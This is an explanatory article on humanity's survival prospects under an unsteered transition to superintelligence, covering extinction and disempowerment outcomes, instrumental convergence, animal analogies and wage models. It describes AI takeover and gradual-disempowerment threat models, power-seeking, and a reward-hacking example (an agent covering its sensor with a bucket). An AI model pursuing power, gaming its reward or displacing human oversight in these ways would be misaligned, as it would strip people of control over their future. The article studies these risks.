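# Humanity's survival prospects if it does not steer the transition to superintelligence

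## What an unsteered transition is, and what survival means

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every field. No such system exists yet, though several of the largest AI companies intend to build one. Most writing about it concerns how to make its arrival go well. A prior question is whether people would survive, and in what position, if it arrived without anyone deliberately shaping how. The answer affects how much effort steering is worth. It also depends a good deal on how the terms are defined, since "survival" can mean living comfortably under somebody else's rule or remaining in charge.

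### Superintelligence, and the choice nobody makes

Definitions of superintelligence differ mainly in whether the AI must outperform individual humans or whole organisations. *The Problem* (2024), a position statement from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines it as AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including military and scientific ability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system about as able as the median person at most cognitive tasks. It defines superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and that works perhaps ten times faster.

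For a question about survival, it is probably better to compare AI with organisations than with individuals. People hold their position on Earth much more through firms, armies and states than through individual cleverness, so an AI that beat every individual but no institution might still lose a conflict. Genewein and colleagues stress that even a system that outperforms organisations remains subject to physics and the limits of computation. AI could also become dangerous before it reaches that level. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of early proposals for handling the problem, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) point out that AIs of merely human intelligence could gain a lot of economic and political influence by copying themselves and coordinating well.

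A transition is unsteered if superintelligence arrives without deliberate collective choices about its goals, its pace or its share of resources. Institutions still make their own choices. Companies train models to behave in ways that customers will pay for, hospitals, banks and ministries each decide which tasks to hand over to AI, and governments back the systems that serve their own power. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), states want AI that serves their interests rather than humanity's, and those that do not put gathering power first are likely to lose influence to those that do.

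In an unsteered transition, no one chooses for humanity as a whole. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) observes that humanity has no defined seat of authority and no explicit objectives, and that its "goals" emerge from culture, markets and competition between ideas. On that description, an unsteered transition is humanity's usual condition applied to an unusual technology. There are exceptions, such as the Kyoto Protocol and the United Nations' development goals, both of which the paper mentions. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* proposes another, a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and the public has accepted it.

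Steering comes in degrees. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), independent auditing of AI companies in the United States was taking shape slowly in November 2026, through state laws, agreements with the White House and wrangling in Congress, while outside evaluators' access still depended on the companies' own policies. This amounts to a little steering, but merely disliking an outcome does not count as steering. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* (2026) that many people now say they oppose handing the future over to AI, and replies that declining a handover is not yet a plan for avoiding one.

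As of December 2026, AI falls short of superintelligence on either definition, but it has passed human experts in parts of intellectual work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, for over a century the most famous open problem about prime numbers. Genewein and colleagues report that in the same year AI systems translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and that they found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted fixes for them. Abilities remain uneven, and Mowshowitz judged OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to be more intelligent than its predecessors but in many ways less useful. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (available chips and power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) grows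 about tenfold a year. AI also speeds up its own development. According to Mother Jones, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that progress at Anthropic is very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because the models help. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts think superintelligence could arrive in 2027.

The takeoff is the period between AI reaching roughly human ability and reaching superintelligence, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it lasts. Sotala and Yampolskiy distinguish the two by whether people have time to correct errors along the way, and count a takeoff of up to a few years as fast.

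### Four outcomes

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three permanent losses that public debate tends to conflate. Extinction means no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. In an irreversible collapse, people remain but have permanently lost the capacity to maintain or rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people could be numerous, healthy and rich, but they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and every realistic way of getting it back.

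Predictions of extinction and disempowerment each need their own evidence. People live all over the world and differ in how much they rely on modern infrastructure, so anyone who argues that global ruin would lead to extinction has to explain why nobody would survive. Anyone who predicts disempowerment has to show more than heavy reliance on machines, because people often delegate while keeping the right to change their minds.

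Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a single quantity between 0 and 1, and they acknowledge that this leaves open how influence is distributed among people. The omission matters here. If one government directs a superintelligence, humanity as a whole has plenty of influence and nearly everybody in it has none. So it helps to split survival further, which gives four outcomes:

- Extinction.
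- Survival without influence: people live on, perhaps in comfort, but no person or human institution can alter the course of events or recover the ability to.
- Survival on terms set by others: a state, a company or a group of AI systems holds the power and grants everyone else some arrangement, such as an income or a protected territory, which they cannot revise on their own.
- Survival with influence: people in general keep enough command of resources and institutions to change how AI operates.

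These categories overlap. If people survive on terms set by an AI they cannot bargain with, they have survived without influence. Civilisation could also collapse without its survivors losing influence, since they may govern themselves perfectly well. The philosopher Adam Bales, whose work Chin and colleagues summarise, distinguishes three ways to lose influence: domination, where AI systems exercise power over people; incapacitation, where they undermine people's ability to get desirable things; and disenfranchisement, where they play the key part in settling humanity's future. Someone who was disenfranchised but not dominated or incapacitated could hardly notice the loss.

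The distinctions change the arithmetic of risk too. Sienicki and Sienicki write the total probability of a permanent loss as

P(loss) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(loss without a catastrophe),

where Q is the chance of avoiding all three losses once a civilisation-scale catastrophe has happened. The last term covers cases such as gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over one decision after another and no disaster ever occurs. Anyone who estimates only the chance of a disaster has tacitly set that term to zero. Nor can one multiply the chances of avoiding each loss separately. If people have a 90% chance of avoiding each of the three, their chance of avoiding all of them lies anywhere between 70% and 90%, depending on how far the losses overlap; the product, 73%, is right only if they are independent.

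Experts' expectations fit the list fairly well. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts published statements into three camps. One expects people to lose control of superintelligence and then die out or live in permanent subjection. Another expects whoever builds it first to keep control of it and overpower everyone else, which for most of humanity would be survival on terms set by others. These two camps roughly agree about the pace of AI progress but disagree about whether anyone can control the result. The third expects AI to take over much human work while people stay in the economy, if only as owners and consumers. That sounds like survival with influence, but its members mostly doubt that AI will become capable enough to disrupt the existing order. Their optimism therefore rests largely on doubt that superintelligence will arrive,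 and is weaker evidence about what would happen if it did.

### The basic argument

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system or an institution acts in line with what people want. The pessimistic case about an unsteered transition starts from doubts about alignment, and its core argument has four steps.

1. AI systems come to exceed people in the abilities that gave people their hold on the planet, such as science, planning and organisation.
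2. At least some of these systems pursue goals that differ from what people want. Developers cannot write down everything they care about, so they reward a stand-in, and the stand-in comes apart from the intention. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, recounts a small example: an agent whose reward depended on seeing few unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head.
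3. Pursuing those goals takes land, energy and materials, and so does keeping people alive.
4. None of this requires malice. If a system gives human survival little weight, it will use what people need, and by step 1 people will be unable to stop it.

Step 3 relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that most open-ended goals give a system reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A system that aims to prove theorems and a system that aims to make steel could both use more power stations, and neither can make progress once it is switched off. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of steps. It found 14 chains of this general kind from 12 speakers, compared with 6 chains from 4 speakers that rested on the claim that the gap in intelligence would make AI uncontrollable.

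The argument has stronger and weaker forms. MIRI holds a very strong one, that extinction is the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like current methods. On their own, the four steps show only that people would lose a contest over resources. To conclude that people would go extinct, one must also assume that the AI's use of resources spreads everywhere, or that sparing people would take more than the AI is willing to give up.

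Some pessimists reach the conclusion by counting possibilities. The human fragility argument in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) is that people could not survive most possible future states of the Earth, so if somebody deploys an AI powerful enough to transform the planet unstoppably, without any effort to make it safe, the result will probably be a state they could not survive. ARCHES grants that nobody picks AI systems at random from all the possible ones. It says the answer depends on the distribution from which the technology comes, which depends on how much effort people collectively put into constraining it.

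The fragility argument applies only partly to an unsteered transition, because even without a collective effort, firms have commercial reasons to sell systems that do what customers ask, and they spend money on this. It is much harder to say how well ordinary commercial care would protect against systems far more capable than the people checking them, and much depends on the answer.

Thorstad disputes the use pessimists make of instrumental convergence. Their argument requires that an agent will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, which is a stronger claim than that power would help it reach its goals, or that it will pursue power at all. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He finds that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical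 theorems about power-seeking establish the strongest claim. He also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone alive with tumours in order to cure cancer sooner, and it declined on moral grounds.

The logical point seems right, and it counts against anyone who moves straight from "power is useful" to "AI will take over". The exchange with GPT-4o is weaker evidence. It shows that the model can recognise the decent answer to a hypothetical question, but not what a far more capable system would do if it had the means to act. Thorstad's objection also applies only to AI systems that seize power, and doesn't address the possibility that people give power away.

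Researchers have begun to treat the thesis as conditional and to test it. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) notes a further objection, that agents with different goals may favour different intermediate strategies, and describes a test called InstrumentalEval. The test gives language models six kinds of task based on the classic drives, such as self-preservation. Other models score each response from 0 to 1, and the result is the share of responses that score above 0.5. Tests like this can reveal a tendency in present systems but cannot settle whether the thesis holds for superintelligence.

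### Butler's conjecture and the option of doing nothing

The hope that machines will look after people is older than computers. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter from the English writer Samuel Butler under the name Cellarius. Butler treated machines as an evolving kingdom of life and expected them to gain supremacy over the Earth. He conjectured that people would do well out of this, because machines depend on people to build, feed and repair them, and would be as badly off without mankind as mankind would be without animals. He added that this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce unaided. He remarked that human interest lay in helping them to do so, but then called for every machine to be destroyed.

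It is hard to know how much of the letter Butler meant. In *Erewhon*, his satirical novel of 1872, he attributed the same hope to people who accept their own subjection, and called it "our danger". Still, the conjecture ties kind treatment to dependence and gives no reason to expect kindness after the dependence ends.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's 2015 survey of responses to AGI risk lists "do nothing" first among the social responses. They argue that ignoring the risk entirely would require confident belief in at least one of four propositions: that AGI is very remote, that it carries no major risk even if built, that little effective work is possible yet, or that the destruction of humanity would not matter. They reject all four, though on remoteness they argue only that experts disagree too much for anyone to be sure either way. Eleven years later, the claim that AGI is very remote has lost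 nearly all its force. A few writers have defended the last proposition, including Hugo de Garis, who suggested it would be better for machines more intelligent than people to replace them. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Sotala and Yampolskiy answer that very intelligent entities might lack consciousness or anything else worth valuing. Of the four propositions, the claim that AGI carries no major risk is the one that still needs an answer.

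Doing nothing in this sense is a deliberate policy, but an unsteered transition can happen without anyone adopting that policy. Every company and government involved might think the danger is grave and still keep building because its rivals do.

### Why the near term and the long term need separate answers

Butler's limit marks a change in what keeps people safe. Today AI systems run on chips, power grids and supply chains that people build and repair. Their independence, meaning how much of their output they could produce without human labour, institutions or infrastructure, is low. People can therefore withhold things AI systems need, or penalise them, if cooperation fails. One could expect humanity to survive the first decades because of this leverage alone, without judging whether AI systems will be kind. As AI systems become more independent, people lose that leverage, and survival comes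 to depend on what the systems aim at and whether any institution still binds them.

Small risks also add up over time. The hazard rate is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate for extinction were a constant 0.1%, humanity would have about a 90% chance of lasting a century and about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. If the rate instead fell quickly enough, the two chances would be close together. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that surviving a set period does not rule out extinction later, and that a civilisation that has not recovered by some date could still recover later.

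## How people treat ants, apes and horses, and what it predicts

Nobody has yet seen a superintelligence deal with people, so writers on AI risk often draw on the long record of how people treat less capable species. Ants are their favourite example. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints answers that the physicist Stephen Hawking gave on Reddit. In one of them, Hawking imagined someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants. If there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, it is "too bad for the ants". Hawking's point was that the danger from superintelligence comes from its competence and doesn't require malice.

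Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, used a building site to make the same comparison in an October 2025 interview. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Newport quotes him as saying that people who put a skyscraper where an ant heap stood are trying to build a skyscraper, not to kill ants. Newport was unimpressed, mainly because Yudkowsky had not explained how anyone would build a superintelligence. That is a fair question for a forecaster, but the comparison is about what happens if a superintelligence exists.

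Both examples rest on the claim that builders can kill whatever lives on a site just by building there and not caring about it. This is plainly true of the anthill, but extending it to ants in general is doubtful, since the ants further up Hawking's hillside are fine. For the dam to predict human extinction, the reservoir would have to cover every place where people live. The historical record is mixed on whether people have ever done that to another species.

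### Which species do well around people

Three variables seem to explain much of how a species fares: how much it competes with people for land and food, how useful it is to people, and whether people control its breeding. The ratings below are rough.

| Species | Overlap with human habitat and resources | Usefulness to people | Human control over breeding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ants | Low | Real, but people can't direct it | None | Abundant, though people destroy nests all the time |
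| Great apes | High | Low | Little outside zoos | Endangered |
| Large mammals of the last ice age | High | High, as meat | None | Mostly extinct |
| Horses | Moderate | High until engines | Nearly complete | Steep fall, no extinction |
| Cattle | High | High | Nearly complete | Very numerous, and slaughtered for food |
| Dogs | Low | High for some tasks, and as company | High for pets, low for strays | Numerous, with very uneven treatment |

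Ants as a group are thriving. In *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, Schultheiss and colleagues (2022) combined 489 studies from every continent where ants live and estimated that almost 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any time. They contain about 12 million tonnes of carbon, more than all wild birds and mammals together and about a fifth as much as humanity. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) reached a compatible figure in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*. They estimated that soil arthropods have a dry mass of about 200 million tonnes, of which ants make up about 10%. Roughly half of dry mass is carbon, so this implies about 10 million tonnes of carbon in ants.

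These totals are uncertain. Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, note that the estimate for ground-dwelling ants is scaled up from about 26,800 square metres of leaf litter, less than four football pitches. There is also no count from before people spread, so nobody can say how much humanity has reduced the number of ants. Schultheiss and colleagues mention a growing number of local studies that record alarming declines in insects. In their own data, traps that measure foraging activity caught about a sixth as many ants in urban green spaces as in savannas. So the anthill story is right about places where people build densely.

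Most of the land isn't like that, and much of what people do to it leaves ants somewhere to live. A timber plantation still has soil, warmth, air and leaf litter. People have never had a reason to remove those things from the whole planet, because they need most of them too. This is probably the main reason ants have survived human indifference, and it may not apply to machines, which don't need breathable air or topsoil.

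Large mammals fared far worse. According to Ritchie (2021), more than 178 of the world's large mammal species died out as humans spread across the continents, and the total mass of wild land mammals has fallen by 85% since the rise of humans. The biggest animals suffered most. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, a review covering roughly the last 50,000 years, counts 57 species of plant-eaters that weighed a tonne or more, of which 11 survive. Scientists argued for two centuries over whether climate or people were to blame. The review finds little support for a major influence of climate and strong, growing support for human pressure. A separate study, *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, used genome data to estimate the past numbers of large species that are still alive, and it also links their declines to the expansion of *Homo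 sapiens* rather than to climate.

This episode bears on an unsteered transition in two ways. First, the hunters had stone tools, no states and no plan, so an extinction can happen without an overwhelming gap in power and without anyone deciding on it. Second, usefulness protects a species only where someone profits from its continued existence. The animals' meat made them worth killing, and since no hunter owned or bred the herd, hardly anyone stood to gain by leaving animals alive for later.

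Wild mammals have continued to decline since then. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that they weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly the same as people and domesticated mammals combined. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals are down to about 60 million, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science, where the researchers work, and their share of all mammal mass has fallen from around half to about 5%. Most of the loss came from shrinking populations of species that still survive. The institute notes that a species can become too rare to play its part in an ecosystem long before it dies out, which is a fair parallel to the difference between disempowerment and extinction.

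### Apes, and whether the gap can repeat

Some writers prefer a comparison with apes to one with ants because the difference in ability is easier to picture. People are somewhat like chimpanzees but cleverer. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* gives the common argument that people control the future of life on Earth, including chimpanzees' future, in a way that chimpanzees do not. All the non-human great apes are endangered or critically endangered. Most people who know anything about apes like them, and some spend their careers protecting them. That goodwill has probably kept several populations going, but apes have also faced logging, farming and hunting by people who bear them no grudge.

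Vinding (2020) argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the comparison with apes is misleading. In his view, the important differences between people and chimpanzees are symbolic language and technology that accumulates over generations. He says each was a step from nothing to something, which can happen only once. Chimpanzees have no physics, for example, but human physics already predicts the motions of planets very accurately, so a better mind could only refine it. People can also use economics, game theory and the theory of computation to reason about minds greater than their own, whereas chimpanzees have no theory of human politics. Vinding adds that both steps came mostly from culture building up over thousands of years, and much less from changes in individual brains.

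He supports this with chess. On the Elo scale, which measures relative strength, a beginner starts at around 300, the best human rating ever is 2882, and estimates put perfect play at about 3600. Human players therefore span most of the range, and the best of them is fairly close to perfect play.

Vinding is persuasive about comprehension, but his own numbers show that it gives little protection. He estimates that the 700-point gap between the human champion and the perfect machine would leave the champion with a winning percentage of about 1.5. The champion understands the rules, the openings and probably most of the reasons for the defeat. If a contest over resources were similar, people would understand what was happening to them far better than apes do and would still lose. Human understanding may also have a ceiling. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer suggests quantum physics as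 a hint that it does, since a century of work has brought little progress towards an intuitive grasp of it.

### Horses, cattle and dogs

Horses are the usual example of a species whose labour was replaced by machines. American farms had roughly 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and roughly 3 million in 1960, according to historical farm statistics. By then, tractors, lorries and cars had taken over most of their work. Tabarrok (2025) discusses the case in *What About The Horses?* because readers kept raising it against his view that AI will not make human labour worthless. Their objection was that AI could do to people what engines did to horses.

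*AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* gives three reasons why AI would not displace workers as engines displaced horses. First, engines could replace horses almost perfectly, while AI is a less exact substitute for people. Second, people become more productive when they have better tools and more capital, which horses cannot use. Third, people own the AI systems and will spend some of the gains on things that other people make. The third reason seems the most important but also the most fragile, since it assumes that people still own the systems and that enough of them do. Whether comparative advantage, the principle that even a less productive party has something worth trading, would keep people fed is a separate question.

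People have a further advantage over horses in that nobody decides how many children humanity has. Horse numbers fell so fast because owners controlled their breeding and bred fewer when the work went. Unemployed people would not dwindle merely because employers no longer needed them, although they could still die out if they lost the means to live. Horses did not go extinct, because many people like riding them, but this preserved far fewer horses than the demand for their labour had.

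Animals that remain useful to people can become very numerous, as cattle have. *Livestock–wildlife interactions* reports that livestock production takes up more than a quarter of the world's land surface, and the mass of domesticated mammals has grown about fivefold since 1850. By survival alone, no large mammals except people have done better than cattle. But owners decide when cattle breed, what they eat and when they die, and over many generations have bred them to suit human needs. Dogs are generally treated more kindly, at least as pets, though this depends on the household, and in many places people shoot or poison strays. People set the conditions in which both animals live, and population figures don't measure how good those conditions are.

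### Is communication what ants lack?

People who hope that a superintelligence would trade with humanity often hear that people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, thinks ants could do useful work that people can't get by force, such as cleaning inside pipes, chasing off other insects, carrying glue into cracks and reporting smoke behind a wall. She therefore rejects the obvious explanation for the lack of trade, which is that ants have nothing people want that people couldn't simply take.

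She checks whether both sides could gain. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs about 2 kilograms of food, or roughly $3 worth of sugar. Foraging ants also feed others at home, so she raises the wage to $5. She estimates the work they could do from meat ants, which take some weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony clears a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot in three weeks, it moves about 70 grams a day, more than the roughly 50 grams of crumbs she guesses a small cafeteria drops. The colony could keep the floor clean for $5 a day, while human cleaners charge about $35 an hour. Sweeping is one of the jobs at which ants have the least advantage over people.

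On this account, people can't make the deal because they can't tell ants what the job is or that a reward will follow. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. Even a very crude message would help both sides. If a colony could understand that leaving the kitchen now would earn it a plate of honey in the garden, it would avoid the poison and the householder wouldn't have to put any down. AI systems and people can already talk to each other, so the reason people don't trade with ants does not apply to them.

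Grace concedes that she expects AI systems to eventually be able to do everything people do, and that people would then be less useful to them than talking ants would be to people. She also accepts that a creature nobody can communicate with is in effect useless, so the treatment of ants might still be evidence about how useless creatures are treated. She replies that even a creature without skills can offer to get out of the way. This helps only if there is somewhere else to go, as there is for ants in a garden. There might not be for people asked to make room for a project on the scale of the planet.

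Critics object that people communicate with many animals and still don't trade with them. A dog learns that sitting gets it a biscuit, and vampire bats keep track of which neighbours have shared food with them, so some animals can grasp the idea of exchange. But people own working animals, even if they occasionally bargain with them. A dog that earns a fortune in films still works for treats, and its owner decides what it gets. If a breed is uncooperative, people breed a more obliging one or turn to another species.

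The objection succeeds against the strong claim that trade needs only communication. It does less damage to Grace's narrower point, because people and dogs share very little language. An owner would gladly reward a dog for not eating things that make it ill, but can't explain the offer. Human history supplies better tests, in which the two sides could talk freely but differed greatly in power. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky's remark that no law of economics guaranteed that Europeans would do better by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land. The two peoples talked and traded, and the colonists took most of the land anyway. Communication makes bargains possible, but the stronger party keeps to them only while it gains more by trading than by taking what it wants.

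### If ants had aligned people

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants had been able to make humans serve their interests. He asks what the ants could sensibly have requested, setting aside how they might have gained this power and whether the humans would obey. He answers with seven short imaginary memoirs by humans whom ants have aligned, each under a different arrangement.

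Ants would presumably ask for things ants understand, and in the first memoir humans provide them by building bridges for the colony and spearing anteaters. The humans never develop a theory of disease, because no ant could have wanted one, so they keep building bridges when colonies start dying of an infection. In the second memoir, the humans have more freedom and are rewarded for killing anteaters near a colony. They cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals beside the nests so that they can kill more of them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and no one could explain it to them afterwards.

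The next three memoirs describe more cautious arrangements. In the first, humans may study the world but act only in the old ways, so they identify a deadly fungus and do nothing useful about it. In the second, humans may only give information. They can tell ants where food and predators are but cannot explain infection to them. In the third, humans may act on their own theories, but only by taking actions that ants would recognise. They steer sick ants away from the nest but may not use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

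In the last two scenarios, humans can do nearly anything. In one, they hold the Ant Hill sacred and fill Mars and then other planets with laboratories to defend it, while the ants stay on Earth in unaltered nests, unaware that other planets exist. In the other, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans do, and sends some ants off at nearly the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant able to consider it would no longer be much like an ant. In practice, the council would follow its own views about what is good for ants.

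Conitzer concludes that many current approaches to alignment research fall short if AI really is to people as people are to ants. His memoirs are less gloomy about survival than they first appear, because only the anteater farms leave the ants worse off than they would be without humans. The plagues would have come anyway, and the humans' fault was failing to stop them. In the sixth memoir, the ants are about as safe as any species could be. But in all seven memoirs, the ants understand too little about their situation to change the arrangement, and they can lose all influence even when the humans sincerely serve them.

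An unsteered transition would probably look most like what the first two memoirs describe, because commercial training rewards what customers know how to ask for. Such training may well produce systems that do the requested work but miss dangers that no customer thought to mention, or even foster them.

### What is different about AI

Unlike ants, which had no part in designing people, people build AI. Conitzer admits that this breaks his analogy but thinks it doesn't matter for his purpose, though it matters a lot for prediction. In the same set of answers as his anthill comparison, Hawking said that a designed AI could in principle have any goals and need not inherit the appetites of an evolved animal. He still accepted the thesis of instrumental convergence, so he expected a very intelligent AI to seek resources. Developers also choose which systems to copy and which to retire, and they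 mostly favour useful and obliging ones. AI is therefore currently in a position like that of dogs, whose breeding people control. That lasts as long as people decide what gets trained and copied, and AI already does part of the work of developing its successors.

The training material is different too. Ants' preferences played no part in human evolution, but language models learn from an enormous body of human writing, which is full of what people want, fear and think they owe one another. An engineer who floods an anthill has almost no idea what that is like for the ants, while a system trained this way would at least have a detailed description of what people stand to lose. Having that description would not by itself make it care. Human writing also describes the extinction of the mammoths in detail, often with little concern.

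AI systems can also talk with people, which people cannot do with ants. If AI systems had any reason to spare people or bargain with them, they could warn them, state terms and hear objections.

Other differences make people less likely to survive than ants. People are large animals that reproduce slowly, so they are far more like the mammals that died out than like ants. The AI also need not be as far above people as the comparison suggests. Conitzer describes a system that understands the world less well than people do in some respects but is much better at engineering. It releases an organism that kills everyone, perhaps by accident, and no rule about how superior minds treat inferior ones would cover that case.

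These histories should not be turned into a probability, because the thousands of species in them were all affected by the same dominant species, with one set of bodily needs and one history. Whether the better comparison for humanity is ants, which survived, or mammoths, which went extinct, depends on facts about AI that no animal case provides: which resources it will want, how much use it will have for people, and who will decide what it becomes. The cases agree much more about influence. Ants number in the quadrillions, cattle are well fed and few wild apes remain, but none of these animals has any say in what people do.

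## What happens when economies and states stop needing people

Butler expected machines to treat people well for as long as machines depended on them. Human institutions may already work in a similar way. A company needs staff and customers, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, so neither can treat all of these people very badly for long. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people in large part because they depend on them, and that AI could end this dependence even if no AI system seeks power. They also presented the argument at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

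### The argument in six claims

The case that Kulveit and colleagues make consists of six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently produce roughly what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without meaning to, because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
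3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Misalignment in one system can worsen it in the others, as when a company spends its profits on changing the law.
6. If all the systems drift together, people could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the end unable to keep themselves alive.

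The argument relies mainly on the idea that institutions are restrained by their dependence on people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that past regimes seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide but still needed human labour, which left people some influence over them, and that regimes eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. This seems to overstate how much dependence restrained past regimes. The Soviet government lasted almost sixty years after the famine of 1932–33. A regime's need for workers and soldiers protects a population as a whole much better than it protects any particular group within it, so dependence has probably been a good safeguard against extinction but has not reliably prevented atrocities.

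### How people could lose the economy

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. People buy most of what the economy produces, largely with money they earned by producing it. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages and the customer has wages to spend.

The change would start with competition between firms. A firm can copy a trained AI system for the price of the compute and run it day and night, without owing it a minimum wage or social security contributions. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes how this might happen. A financial firm adopts AI trading systems and beats its rivals, who then do the same. Later, a company board tries to overrule its AI systems and the share price plummets, because the systems had a far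 better strategy. The early adopters would feel successful, and nothing would prompt them to stop. People would have less reason to train for jobs that AI may soon do, and employers would have less reason to teach them, so human skills would start to decline before AI had fully replaced workers.

As AI takes over work, less money reaches households as wages. Unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale, households have less to spend, and firms have less reason to make what households want. Strikes lose their force when employers can replace the strikers with AI, and boycotts do little damage when consumers are a small part of the market. If AI systems also choose what companies invest in and whom they buy from, people lose influence over production even where they still have money.

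The evidence is weaker for the later steps in this chain. Firms already leave some trading, logistics and product recommendation to software. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite a finding that AI development has lowered labour's share of income across European regions. But they also call AI's economic effects outside narrow applications such as coding disappointing so far. Nobody has observed an economy in which human consumers stopped mattering.

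### Why wages could rise before they collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into small tasks that complement one another, so that a shortage in one holds back the rest. Let Φ be the fraction of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, in units that do equal amounts of work. Machines spread out over the tasks they can do, and people over the rest. Labour is scarcer than capital, and earns more, as long as

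K/Φ > L/(1 − Φ).

In words, there must be more capital per automated task than labour per remaining task.

Automating one more task affects wages in two ways. Plentiful machines replace scarce people, so output grows and the tasks that people still do become more valuable. But the displaced workers compete for those tasks, which lowers pay. At first the gain in output outweighs the added competition, and wages rise. Later, few tasks remain for displaced workers to move into, and wages fall.

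Wages can fall abruptly. In one example, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour and the tasks are strong complements. Wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, start to fall at around 83%, and have lost about 85% of their value by the time machines can do 91%. Only people can do the remaining 9%, but there are too many workers for those tasks.

Investment tends to push wages back up, because adding machines makes workers scarce again. Wages therefore depend on whether automation outpaces investment. Korinek and Suh simulate several cases.

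| Scenario | Wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise indefinitely |
| Machines can do every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Machines can do every task within 5 years | Collapse after about three years |
| A burst of automation, then a long tail of harder tasks | Collapse, then recover from around year nine |
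| Steady automation, but production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals | Peak after about ten years; labour stops being scarce after about 25 |

Wages can also keep growing if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge. Reserving jobs would mostly take collective decisions, so it is less likely in an unsteered transition.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more reassuring about pay. In his model, once AI does all the work that growth depends on, people earn at most the cost of the compute needed to do their jobs. Pay stays above zero because compute is scarce and has other uses. But compute keeps growing while the supply of human skill does not, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, and that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ and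 might one day reach 10⁵⁴. On these figures, the world's computers now match between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains, but human thought would eventually be a negligible fraction of all computation.

Restrepo also proves that total wages cannot fall below their level before AGI. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way, their output would be worth as much as their pre-AGI wages. If markets already put everyone where they add most to output, this move cannot raise total output, so the workers must already earn at least that much outside the zone.

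This seems to contradict the collapse that Korinek and Suh find, but the two start from different points. Restrepo's proof assumes an economy with no compute at all before AGI, while Korinek and Suh's simulations begin with machines doing about 61% of tasks. In their basic model, wages after the collapse also equal those in an economy without any automation, which is a little over a third of the starting wage with the numbers they chose. Both results can therefore be true, and Restrepo's does not rule out a large fall from modern wages.

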